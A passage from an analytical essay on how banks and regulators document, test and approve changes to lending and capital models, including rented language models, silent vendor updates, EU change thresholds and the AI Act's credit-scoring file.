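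The OCC groups the remaining three components under "assurance", meaning evidence that controls continue to work. Third-party risk belongs there because the bank depends on the vendor for part of that evidence. The vendor also matters elsewhere in the framework, since a bank's inventory may show where a system came from and the bank may review privacy again when it changes vendors.

The materiality of the use may determine how much a bank tests, how often, and how independent the testers are. A summary that helps decide a $40,000 loan presumably warrants more testing than a summary of meeting minutes.

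The purpose component contains the most useful suggestion for documentation. Before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may write down what the system should and should not do, what data it may use, what actions it may take and when the bank would suspend it. Our bank might write that the model summarizes income documents, never recommends approval and has no access to the payment system. To audit a single summary later, the bank would also need the applicant's documents, its instructions to the model, the output and the name of the model version. The vendor has to supply the version name, but the bank can keep the other records without the vendor's help.

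### What the vendor knows and the bank does not

The difficulty with vendors is older than generative AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to require "developmental evidence" from vendors on a product's components, design and intended use. The regulators also wanted vendors to provide test results and state the product's limitations, and banks to find out what data the vendor had used and how well it represented their own situation. If a vendor would not show its code, banks could rely more on testing how outputs responded to changes in inputs, and on comparisons with other models.

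The 2026 guidance has a similar aim but sets lower expectations for vendors. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that banks "may not receive from the vendor the underlying code, data, or methodology". It still considers understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance to be sound practice, but does not explain how a bank can understand data it never receives. The guidance excludes generative models, so a bank that rents one has only the general principle to guide it.

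The bank does usually receive a system card, a document that an AI company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. Some system cards are much longer than a bank's file on its own model. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has about 120 pages. A short passage describes the training data, listing public web pages up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, material from contractors and consenting users, and text that Anthropic generated. A bank could not tell from this whether the training data included a farmer's tax return.

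Set against the record of the loan-default model, a typical system card would give our bank roughly this.

| What the bank would record for its own model | What a system card usually offers |
|---|---|
| Purpose, and uses to avoid | General uses and prohibited ones; nothing about this bank's task |
| Data source and snapshot | Broad types of source and a cutoff date |
| Exclusions, with reasons | A general account of filtering |
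| Code, settings and seed | Little or nothing |
| Rejected alternatives | Little or nothing |
| Test results | Many results on general abilities and safety, few on documents like the bank's |
| Known limits | General ones, such as invented facts |
| Approver | The company's release decision, sometimes with its reasons |

The table makes the system card look worse than it is. AI companies write these cards for the public, and much of their content concerns dangers that don't arise in lending, such as help with biological weapons. Full access to the training data wouldn't solve the bank's problem either. An analyst can count the self-employed borrowers among the loan-default model's 412,000 loans and conclude that its forecasts for them are weak. But counting the tax returns in the training data of a language model, which covers a large part of the public internet, wouldn't show how well the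 model reads one. Testing the model on tax returns would be quicker and more informative.

The bank needs the vendor's records to answer some questions. If it tests the model on published sample tax returns, the answers may have been in the model's training data, which would make the score too high. The bank can avoid this by using its own private files. However, it cannot use tests to determine whether the vendor had the right to use its training data, or why the vendor trained the model to refuse certain requests. When an update makes the summaries worse, the bank can measure how much worse they are, but only the vendor can trace the problem to a change in training.

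### Testing, contracts and silent updates

The best substitute for the missing records is a test on the bank's own cases. Our bank could take 300 past applications from self-employed people whose income its loan officers had already worked out by hand, and compare the model's figures with theirs. Even if the model makes no serious errors, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because a model that fails once in 100 cases has roughly a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At 5,000 such applications a year, a 1% error rate would produce about 50 wrong summaries. The bank should also run the same files several times, since a language model may answer differently each time.

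Such a test applies only to the version the bank tested, and an AI company can replace the model behind a service without telling its customers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart, on the same questions about whether a number was prime. The March version got 84% right and the June version 51%, partly because the June version responded less well to an instruction to reason step by step. A customer who relied on that instruction would have got worse answers even if the model had not become worse at mathematics.

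Several AI companies let customers protect themselves through version pinning, which means requesting a specific, dated version of a model instead of the newest one. This gives the bank time to run its 300 files through the next version before switching. The bank should compare the two versions' results file by file, because averages can mislead. If each version gets six files wrong, their error rates are the same, but the new version's six errors may all concern farmers, whose income varies with the season.

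A bank can pin a version only until the AI company retires it, and must then move to a new one whether or not it has passed the bank's tests. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That is enough for 300 files, but it may be too short for a bank whose validators are already behind.

A pinned model can also behave differently because the systems that run it have changed. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computing infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault sent requests to misconfigured servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic said its evaluations had not detected the decline that users were reporting. A bank should therefore rerun some of its test files regularly, even when the version name stays the same.

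A bank that wants more control can download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and use it on its own computers. Nobody can then change the model without the bank's knowledge. But the bank must pay to run it, and may learn nothing more about the training data.

Everything else depends on the contract. The bank could ask for notice of updates, a minimum period in which the old version stays available, test results on request, prompt reports of incidents, and a right to audit. A large bank may get some of these terms, but a small one will often have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Insurance may not protect the bank where the contract doesn't. According to a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker, standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage, and US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025, presumably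 from a small number.

On September 11, 2026, four American agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third parties with a version that would give banks less help with these negotiations. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the new text omits the lists of factors for banks to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring vendors. It also says that some newer financial technology companies may not be permitted to share information that a bank requests, and lets the bank decide whether other factors make up for this. A bank could use the same reasoning to justify renting a language model from a company that withholds information.

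The proposal reserves the label "higher-risk" for relationships whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or material financial harm. The word "disruption" fits an outage better than a silent update, which changes the answers while the service keeps running. Examiners could read the word broadly, but the agencies would do better to mention product changes too. They still have time, since they extended the comment period to December 16 (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

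The proposal recognizes that banks may join a consortium to manage third-party risk together, which could help with records. Fifty small banks that rent the same model could pay for one thorough set of tests and bargain as a group for notice of updates. Each bank would still need to test its own use of the model and would remain liable for the vendor's conduct when the vendor carries out regulated banking activities on its behalf.

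### How many firms depend on vendors

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and markets, published a survey of firms' use of AI in November 2024. Among the 118 firms that responded, a third of AI uses came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. Of these firms, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The firms understood third-party models less well than those they had built themselves.

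These figures are two years old, and the firms may have overrated their own understanding. The share of uses also doesn't show how important each use was. Still, the survey found that dependence on vendors had roughly doubled in two years, when generative models were only beginning to spread through finance. The three most common model providers also made up 44% of all those that firms named, so one faulty update could affect many firms at once.

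A supervisor might be able to get answers from a vendor when a bank cannot, because American bank regulators have the authority to examine some of the companies that provide services to banks. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, lacked this authority when GAO reviewed the oversight of AI in finance in May 2025, and GAO repeated its earlier advice that Congress consider granting it. GAO also found that the NCUA's guidance on model risk was limited in scope and detail, and recommended that the agency update it.

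Credit unions are often small and buy much of their technology, so their regulator, the NCUA, has the greatest need to examine vendors, but it was the only regulator that could not. The NCUA is one of the four agencies behind the September proposal on third parties, which will give credit unions the same advice as banks. However, an agency cannot use guidance to give itself new powers over vendors.

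### Singapore's broader approach

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks, insurers and other financial firms, instead proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that explicitly include generative AI and AI agents. Under the proposal, a firm would identify where it uses AI, keep an up-to-date inventory, and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Controls would then cover the whole life of a system, including data, third-party risk, testing, monitoring and changes. Firms would have 12 months to prepare.

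Our bank's income summaries would clearly fall under such guidelines, no matter who built the model. The bank would have to consider how much its loan officers rely on the summaries. If they approve nearly every applicant whose estimated income is high enough, the human decision adds little protection, and the rating should reflect that.

MAS guidelines are not legally binding either, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it judges how risky the firm is. Firms therefore have more reason to keep records than in the United States, where the agencies promise not to criticize non-compliance. The MAS approach also costs firms more, particularly small ones that use AI for minor tasks, although the proposal would let firms match their controls to the risk.

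In December 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a paper on AI model risk that described how banks deal with vendors that disclose little. Some banks ran extra tests to make up for missing information, prepared fallback plans, and added contract terms on performance, audits and notice when a vendor introduces AI into a product. American banks have largely the same options. A financial supervisor can press a bank to ask for the training record of a vendor's model, but the AI company can still refuse to provide it.

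## Bank capital models and the approval of changes

Our bank does not need approval from American supervisors before it uses the loan-default model to decide who gets a loan. The rules are stricter when a bank uses its own estimates of default to calculate how much capital it needs, meaning shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In the European Union, a bank needs permission to use a model this way and must ask again before making a large change to it.

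### Why these models need permission

A bank's required capital is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, the bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, which is higher for riskier loans. Under the standardized approach, the law sets the weights, and most personal loans get 75%. Suppose our bank were in the euro area and had €1 billion of personal loans. It would count them as €750 million and, at the basic requirement of 8%, would need €60 million of capital. (Real banks need more, because supervisors add buffers.)

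With permission, the bank can calculate the weights from its own estimates instead. Regulators call this the internal ratings-based approach. For personal loans, the capital needed per euro lent is

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

PD is the probability that a borrower defaults within a year, and LGD is the share of the loan that the bank then loses. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly defaults depend on the state of the economy. The term with N is the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts PD because the bank should already have set money aside for ordinary losses.

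If the bank loses half of every defaulted loan and estimates that 2% of borrowers will default, it needs €51.5 million of capital. If it estimates 1%, it needs €40.7 million. Halving the estimate frees almost €11 million, which the bank can use to support more lending or pay out to shareholders, even though its borrowers are no safer.

Underestimating defaults lowers required capital much less for risky loans, because the formula assumes that risky borrowers' defaults depend less on the economy. Our loan-default model forecast 4% defaults when the true figure was 5%. This error would reduce required capital by only about 2%, from €59.0 million to €57.8 million. A supervisor who looked only at capital could easily overlook the error.

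Large euro-area banks used internal models for about 60% of their credit-risk exposure amounts in June 2024, according to the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025). Newer EU rules limit the total capital a bank can save by using these models. They set a floor under each bank's risk-weighted assets, and the floor will reach 72.5% of the standardized figure in 2030. A bank above the floor can still reduce its capital requirement by lowering its risk estimates.

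### What the bank must write down

Article 175 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, the EU's main law on bank capital, requires banks to document their rating systems. A rating system includes the models, data, staff and controls that a bank uses to sort borrowers into risk grades and assign a default estimate to each grade. The bank must record how the system works, why it chose its rating criteria, and how it defines default and loss. For a statistical model, it must also set out the theory, assumptions, mathematics and data sources, and state when the model doesn't work well. The bank must also document all major changes so that the supervisor can identify those made since the last review.

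Under the same article, a bank that uses a vendor's model must satisfy the supervisor that it meets the documentation requirements, even if the vendor treats its method or data as a trade secret. The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, goes further in the June edition of its guide to internal models. It wants contracts to give supervisors full and timely access to all the information they require, including every development detail of a model built outside the bank (ECB, 2026). An American bank that rents a model may have to accept whatever information the vendor offers. In the EU, a vendor that wants to sell capital models has a commercial reason to share its records, because a bank may not get permission to use them otherwise.

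The ECB wants the documentation to let a qualified outsider understand and replicate the model's development. For machine learning, this means storing the random seeds and sometimes the order of the observations in the training data, since some methods learn from one part of the data at a time and produce a different model if the order changes. Few other regimes go into this much detail.

Each bank should also keep a register of its capital models. It lists each model's owner, range of loans covered, approval date, any restrictions, main weaknesses, and main changes with version numbers. Past versions should stay on the register for at least three years, or longer if necessary. Three years is rather short for personal loans, many of which run for five years.

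The guide is not law. Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt (2026) report in *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* that the ECB has expressly stated that its supervisory expectations are non-binding. But the ECB also decides whether a bank may use its model, and it explains in the guide how it interprets the binding rules. A bank that ignores the guide will have to show that it complies with the law in some other way.

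### How banks sort their changes

A bank must place each change to an approved model in one of three classes. Material changes need the supervisor's permission. The bank must notify the supervisor of some smaller changes at least two months in advance, which gives the supervisor time to object and reclassify them as material. The bank reports the rest afterwards, at least once a year.

These classes come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014). On March 30, 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, sent the Commission a proposed revision. The *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would greatly reduce the number of material changes, but it needs the Commission's endorsement before it takes effect.

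The draft keeps the numerical thresholds. A change is material if it lowers the risk-weighted assets covered by the rating system by 15% or more, or those of the whole banking group by 1.5% or more. A change that lowers the rating system's risk-weighted assets by at least 5% requires advance notice. Only decreases count, because the supervisor mainly worries about banks holding too little capital.

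Suppose our bank's group has €50 billion of risk-weighted assets for credit risk, of which €4 billion comes from personal loans. If no other criterion applied, three possible new versions of the loan-default model would have these results.

| Risk-weighted assets for personal loans after the change | Fall for the rating system | Fall for the group | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3.9 billion | 2.5% | 0.2% | Report the change afterwards |
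| €3.7 billion | 7.5% | 0.6% | Give two months' notice |
| €3.3 billion | 17.5% | 1.4% | Get permission |

Under the group threshold, even a small percentage change to a big model can require permission. If the same bank had a mortgage model covering €10 billion of risk-weighted assets, a change that cut them by 8% would be well below the 15% limit. But the cut would be €800 million, or 1.6% of the group's total, so the bank would need permission.

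Some changes need permission whatever their effect on capital. In the EBA's draft, these include switching between a simple linear model, a simple non-linear model and a more complex one, such as a random forest or a neural network. If our bank had started with a regression, it would need permission to replace it with several hundred decision trees even if its capital stayed the same. The EBA reasons that such a change can look harmless in one phase of the business cycle but have a large effect in another.

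Other criteria depend more on the bank's judgment. A change also needs permission if it alters the ranking of borrowers, or their distribution across grades, "in a fundamental manner", but each bank defines its own measure and threshold for this. Retraining the loan-default model could change every tree, so this criterion would probably decide whether the second version needs permission. A bank with a lenient definition could retrain more freely than its competitors. The ECB tries to limit this by having a separate unit confirm each classification, and banks must tell supervisors when they change their policy on material changes.

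### Splitting, netting and the documents behind a change

A bank might split a large change into two smaller ones to stay below the 15% threshold. Two successive cuts of 9% lower risk-weighted assets by 17.2% in total, since 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.828. Both the 2014 regulation and the EBA's draft forbid splitting a material change into less important parts. The draft allows an exception for a change that takes more than a year to introduce, provided the bank notifies the supervisor of its plan.

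A bank could also do the opposite and combine changes to get a lower classification. Suppose our bank makes one modification that lowers risk-weighted assets by 18% and another that raises them by 6%. Measured together, they may stay below the threshold. In its guide, the ECB says banks should not combine unrelated changes for this purpose. Under the EBA's draft, however, banks would have to assess modifications of different kinds as one change if they make them at the same time. They would have to show each modification's effect separately, so a supervisor could see the offset, but the total would apparently determine the class. The EBA or the ECB should settle this before the new rules apply.

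The documents a bank must submit depend on how the change is classified. For any change, the EBA wants a description and the reason for it, including whether it fixes a problem found by the bank or a supervisor. The bank must also confirm that the right people approved the change, give the approval date, and explain the classification. An internal reviewer independent of the developers must have checked that explanation. For a material change, the bank adds the full validation report and the technical documents. The supervisor therefore receives what is essentially a change log with reasons, without having to ask for it.

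### Faster approvals, with a limit on the benefit

In responses to the EBA's consultation, banks wrote that approval of model changes had sometimes taken several years. The EBA accepted that slow approvals were delaying improvements, and that the number of requests was keeping supervisors from examining risks on their own initiative. It considered relying on the numerical thresholds alone, but estimated that about 70% of the material changes of the previous three years would no longer have counted as material, which it thought was too many.

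On the day the EBA finished its draft, the ECB (2026) announced a faster procedure of its own. In 2025 it carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models, and banks' requests for approval triggered more than 90% of them. Since October 1, 2026, a bank can generally introduce a material change shortly after submitting a complete application, if its internal control function credibly confirms that the changed model complies with the rules. The ECB can still make a bank wait in sensitive cases.

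In exchange, the bank gets little of the capital benefit at first. The ECB applies a floor of 98% of the current risk weights until it has investigated the new model on site. In the last row of the table, our bank could use the new version but would have to count €3.92 billion of risk-weighted assets rather than €3.3 billion. At the basic 8% requirement, its required capital would fall by €6.4 million instead of €56 million.

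This arrangement suits a bank that wants a more accurate model better than one that mainly wants to save capital. But the floor applies only to changes that need approval. If our bank's new version reduced risk-weighted assets by 14.9% and met no other criterion for materiality, the bank would only have to give notice, and could then save about €48 million of capital. With a reduction of 15.1%, it would need approval and would save only €6.4 million until the ECB's investigation. The incentive to stay just below the 15% threshold is therefore stronger than before, and the EBA's shorter list of material changes would leave more room to do so. Supervisors should look closely at changes that reduce risk-weighted assets by between 10% and 15%, which they have two months to reclassify.

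### Machine learning and the frequency of retraining

In its guide, the ECB uses "machine learning" for techniques that have many parameters, can represent complicated relationships and are hard to explain. The term excludes ordinary linear and logistic regressions. A bank may use machine learning in a capital model, but it has to justify the added complexity by showing better performance or better decisions.

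Validators should test how much the results depend on the chosen settings and on randomness in training, and pay particular attention to data from borrowers and periods that the developers did not use. If the link between a borrower's data and the estimate is not obvious, the bank should use explanation tools that show how much each factor contributes, overall and for individual predictions. Validators should examine these tools every year, since an explanation produced by a second model can also be wrong.

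The ECB sets no fixed interval for retraining. Banks must review their estimates at least once a year, and sooner if new information appears, but they may conclude that the old estimates are still good. For some important models, small changes in the ranking of borrowers can have a large effect on capital. The ECB wants banks to check at least every three years whether adding the latest data to the development sample would give materially different results.

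There is no maximum frequency for retraining either, but the EBA discourages doing it often. It argues that credit risk, unlike market risk, should not change often, so a model's parameters should generally be stable. A bank that regularly updates a machine-learning model should analyze why it needs to. A break in economic conditions, the bank's processes or the data might be a good reason. Some banks had asked for lighter treatment of routine recalibration, warning that the rules might deter the development of machine learning. The EBA refused and confirmed that banks must assess every update of a capital model under the rules on model changes.

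Under the EBA's draft, a bank that adds the latest year of data normally only has to report the change afterwards. It must give notice first if it re-estimates the model on data beyond this annual addition. Few banks would want to retrain their capital model every week, because they would have to classify 52 changes a year.

The ECB nevertheless allows "dynamic" models, which adapt or recalibrate themselves in response to new data. The bank must explain why it needs such a model and monitor how each update affects the results. It must also prevent the model from automatically introducing any change that needs permission or advance notice. Small changes can add up to a material one, as they can with trading algorithms, and the bank's monitoring should show when this has happened.

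If a dynamic model lowers risk-weighted assets by 0.5% every week, a bank that compares each version with the previous week's will never see a change of more than 0.5%. Compared with the version that the supervisor approved, the fall passes 15% in week 33 and reaches 23% after a year (0.995^52 ≈ 0.77). The bank can detect this cumulative fall only if it keeps the approved version and runs it on the same loans as the current one. For a model that updates itself, a preserved reference version may be more useful than a long description of the algorithm.

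A bank may also want to retrain a model more often for lending decisions than for capital calculations, and the ECB warns that this adds risks. EU law requires banks to use their capital estimates in their own risk management, partly because a bank that relies on one forecast for its business and gives its supervisor another probably doesn't believe the second. If the lending version starts to differ from the capital version, the bank needs a record that explains why.

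### What inspectors found in approved models

The ECB has published unusually good evidence on approved models. From 2016 to 2021 it ran the Targeted Review of Internal Models to check whether differences in banks' capital requirements reflected real differences in risk. Its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks. In the final report, from April 2021, the ECB counted more than 5,800 deficiencies, or about 29 per investigation, and classified about 30% of them as highly severe, or about nine per investigation.

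These banks had permission to use their models and a legal duty to document them. Inspectors still found problems in how the banks estimated defaults and losses, in their data and in their validation. The resulting measures and model changes raised the risk-weighted assets of the models involved by about 12%, or roughly €275 billion. At the basic 8% capital requirement, this adds €22 billion to the capital the banks must hold.

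The review shows that approval and extensive documentation don't guarantee a sound model. But a deficiency could be anything from a minor departure from the rules to a serious underestimate, and some of the increase in risk-weighted assets came from the ECB's stricter reading of the rules. The ECB also had no comparison group of poorly documented models, so the review can't show how much worse those would have been.

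The inspectors probably couldn't have found many of the errors without good records. An inspector checking whether a bank has left bad years out of its average default rate, for example, needs the historical data, the calculation and the reason for the exclusion. The review is better evidence for combining records with inspection than for either alone. But inspection on this scale is expensive, and the review took five years.

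The ECB now cites the review, along with the EBA's program to repair internal models, as a reason for faster approvals. It believes that compliance and banks' own control functions have substantially improved. This is plausible, because the banks had to fix what the inspectors found, but the ECB is judging its own project. Inspectors no longer needed for routine approvals could repeat the review on a random sample of models, which would provide better evidence.

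### Predicted and actual defaults in German banks

Another way to test a capital model is to compare its estimates with later defaults. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig did this in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (ECB working paper, 2016; *Journal of Finance*, 2022), using loan-level data from Germany, where banks began to use their own models to calculate capital requirements in 2007. The banks moved their portfolios to the internal approach gradually, so for some years the researchers could compare loans under it with loans under the standardized approach.

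The working paper reports that banks' regulatory estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. Loans made under the internal approach had higher default and loss rates than the comparison loans, but lower risk weights. The underestimates were larger at banks that had more to gain from them.

Banks charged higher interest rates on loans made under the internal approach, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than the estimates implied. If so, poor statistics don't fully explain the low estimates. The interest rate also recorded the bank's opinion of the risk, and probably did so more faithfully than the estimate, because the bank would lose money by setting the rate too low.

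One objection is that the data include the financial crisis. Banks are supposed to base these estimates on average default rates over many years, so actual defaults should exceed them in a bad year. This weakens the comparison between predicted and actual defaults. The comparison between the two approaches is less affected, because both groups of loans went through the same crisis. The crisis also doesn't explain why the underestimates were larger at banks with more to gain.

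Other researchers have reached more favorable conclusions about internal models. Doriana Cucinelli and colleagues (2018) studied 177 western European banks from 2008 to 2015 and found that those using internal models contained the rise in bad loans better than the others. But banks that choose the internal approach tend to be large and to have more experienced risk managers, so the models may not explain the difference. A bank can also choose borrowers well and still understate its risk to its supervisor.

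The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, estimated in 2013 that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in their assets. This is evidence that manipulation did not cause all the variation. It is little help in judging whether banks' risk estimates were too low on average, since all banks could have been optimistic by a similar amount.

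Matthew Plosser and João Santos (2018) controlled for differences between borrowers by studying large American loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities than other banks did for the same loan. This result, from a different country and a different study design, supports the German finding that incentives affect the estimates.

None of these researchers measured the quality of the training records, so they can't tell us whether the German banks with thorough files made smaller errors, or whether a stricter documentation duty would have helped. They do show that supervisors shouldn't treat an approved file as proof of a good estimate. A developer can document a biased choice well, for instance by giving a respectable reason for leaving out a bad year. The file should therefore contain the forecasts in a form that lets somebody compare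 them later with defaults, and ideally with the interest rates the bank charged.

The findings on German banks also predate the ECB's targeted review. The review may have reduced the underestimates, but researchers would have to repeat the study with newer loans to find out whether it has.

### Self-updating models in Britain and Canada

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the 2014 regulation in its own law, so British rules on capital models started from the same classes of change. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles (SS1/23) apply to banks with permission to use internal models for capital, but cover all of those banks' models, including those for lending or pricing. The principles took effect in May 2024.

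The regulator expects banks to test self-recalibrating models over a period of time. These tests should catch the model that changes by 0.5% a week, as long as the bank uses a fixed reference version. The regulator sets no equivalent of the 15% threshold for models in general, so our bank would have to decide how far its lending model may change before it needs a new validation. A threshold based on capital wouldn't be much use for this. The share of applicants whose decision changes would be a better measure.

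Before the principles took effect, British banks had to assess themselves against them and plan how to fix any gaps. Banks should also update the assessment every year. The assessments are confidential, and without published totals, outsiders can't tell how many banks have self-updating models, let alone how many test them properly.

Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and small lenders, and explicitly covers AI and machine learning. It therefore covers many firms and models that the British principles and the 2026 American guidance leave out.

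Under E-23, a firm rates each model's risk and adjusts its controls accordingly. The rating reflects the model's complexity and autonomy, so a model that retrains itself without human approval should generally get a high rating and closer monitoring. A small insurer that uses a self-updating model to sort emails could still apply much lighter controls than a bank that uses one for loans.

The Canadian approach can cover more kinds of harm than the EU's capital thresholds. A new version of our loan-default model might lead the bank to refuse far more self-employed applicants while leaving its capital almost unchanged. The EU thresholds would not catch this, although the separate test for changes in ranking might. A Canadian firm could treat the refusals as a reason for review, but it could also set its limits so loosely that no change ever triggers a review.

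Neither SS1/23 nor E-23 requires the supervisor to approve changes to ordinary lending models. Approving every weekly update would be impossible, and approving every retraining would recreate the queue that European supervisors have just tried to shorten. For models that update themselves, it would be more practical for supervisors to approve the limits within which a model may change, and to require that it stop updating when it reaches them. The ECB's demand that banks block automatic material changes comes close to this. The British and Canadian supervisors could ask for the same in their guidance, at least for models that decide large numbers of loans.

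## Credit decisions about individuals

The rules on capital models guard against underestimating the chance of default, but overestimating it is the greater risk for a loan applicant. If the second version of the loan-default model raises a self-employed baker's estimated chance of default from 6% to 9%, the baker may not get the loan. Laws on credit decisions therefore require some records that are not needed for capital rules, such as the reasons for each refusal and the model's accuracy for different groups of people.

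### Wrong refusals are hard to detect

A bank finds out that it made a mistake when a borrower defaults, but not when it refuses someone who would have repaid, because a refused applicant has no repayment history. If the bank's model is too harsh on self-employed people, few of them will get loans. The next version will then have little data on how they repay, so retraining can preserve the mistake.

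The best remaining evidence is a record of every application, including the refused ones, and tests that compare results between groups. But lenders often don't know which groups their applicants belong to, because American rules generally forbid them to ask about race, sex, religion or national origin, with exceptions such as mortgages. Analysts testing for discrimination often have to guess these traits from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

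### The EU AI Act's file on a credit-scoring system

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless they only detect fraud. Under Article 11, the developer must prepare technical documentation before anyone uses the system, and must keep it up to date. If our bank were in the EU and built the loan-default model for its own use, this duty would fall on the bank. (Companies that train general-purpose models have separate duties.)

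The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the file. The bank must describe the development steps, the training methods, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. It must also give the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data, and explain how it obtained, selected, labeled and cleaned the data. This explanation should cover the payment-holiday loans, because leaving them out was a selection choice. The file must also include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

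The bank must also report the model's accuracy for the specific groups it intends to use it on, and how it measured potentially discriminatory impacts. Our bank's overall figure of 78% wouldn't be enough. The model might rank self-employed applicants correctly in only 65% of pairs, and the overall figure wouldn't show this because there are so few of them.

Annex IV is less demanding about reproducing the model. It requires a general description of the training data but doesn't mention storing the data or the random seeds. This is probably the right priority for borrowers, who gain more from group results than from an exact rerun, but an auditor who suspects that the description is false would still want the data.

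The act requires the bank to describe in detail any changes it has already planned, such as retraining, and to include the test reports for them. The bank might write that it will retrain the model every six months on the latest three years of loans, keep the same inputs, and reject any version that lowers the approval rate for self-employed applicants by more than two percentage points. Under Article 43, changes planned in this way don't require a new compliance assessment if the system continues to learn after deployment. An unplanned change requires one if it affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose.

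This resembles approving the limits within which a model may change, except that the bank sets the limits itself. For credit scoring, the bank also does the assessment, without an outside certifier. A vague plan could therefore cover almost any retraining, so a supervisor should first check whether the plan contains numbers.

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must also be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the act, requires these logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Six months is clearly too short for our bank, which needs a year to learn which forecasts were right. The technical documentation must be kept for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article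 18*.

Lenders must delete sensitive data used to test for bias, such as ethnic origin or health, sooner than the rest of the evidence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets them use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias when no other data would do. They must record why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. A later auditor can't repeat the test, so the signed report has to describe the method and results in enough detail to be useful without the data.

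More bodies can get access to the file than to a capital file. Financial supervisors normally enforce the act at banks, and a breach of these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National bodies that enforce equality law can also get the documents they need for their work. Since the amendment, they request these documents through the supervisor, which must get them from the bank if it doesn't already have them. Capital rules don't give access to any equivalent body whose job is to protect applicants.

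### Combining the new file with existing ones

Under Articles 18 and 19 of the AI Act, financial institutions keep their technical documentation and logs as part of the files that EU financial law already requires, so they don't need a separate archive. Banks can also meet most of the act's quality management requirements through their existing governance rules. These provisions don't reduce what a bank must document. A file prepared to meet capital requirements may show that 2% of borrowers in a grade default, as forecast, but contain nothing about which applicants the bank refuses.

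In late 2025 the EBA compared the AI Act with the rules for banks and payment firms. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, the EBA concentrated on credit scoring and told the European Commission that financial law already addresses key requirements of the act. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need to issue new guidelines, although banks might need some effort to combine the two sets of rules. The rules do overlap, since the EBA's 2020 guidelines on lending already ask banks that use automated models to understand the quality of their data and to detect and prevent bias.

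A mapping of this kind compares legal texts, not what banks do. The same Linklaters article reports that the ECB found only a few firms that effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI models. An overlap between old and new rules won't help a bank that has neglected its data records under the old ones.

The 2026 amendment may also help banks that depend on vendors. If our bank used the rented language model to score applicants, rather than to summarize their documents, it would be the developer of a high-risk system. The bank and the AI company would then have to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the bank needs to comply. The European Union has now made breaches of this duty subject to fines. An AI company could still turn down a small bank if it decided the business wasn't worth the effort.

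### A start date in December 2027

These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. The amendment moved the date for credit scoring to December 2, 2027, because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their enforcement authorities. Small and mid-sized firms will be able to use a simplified documentation form.

Many models already in use may remain exempt for much longer. The duties apply to a system that entered service before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline. The amendment does not define a significant change or mention retraining in this context. Our bank deployed its model in March 2026 and could argue that a version with new trees but the same inputs and kind of algorithm has the same design.

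The exemption gives lenders a reason to put new systems into service before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them. An old design isn't necessarily worse for borrowers, but the exemption would be hard to justify for a model the lender had retrained ten times. The Commission has to issue guidelines on the high-risk duties, and could use them to explain that a retrained model counts as changed if the retraining alters many of its decisions.

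### What an American lender must tell a refused applicant

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act's file. The main law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender must normally notify a refused applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either give the specific principal reasons or explain the right to ask for them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough, and there is no exception for complicated models.

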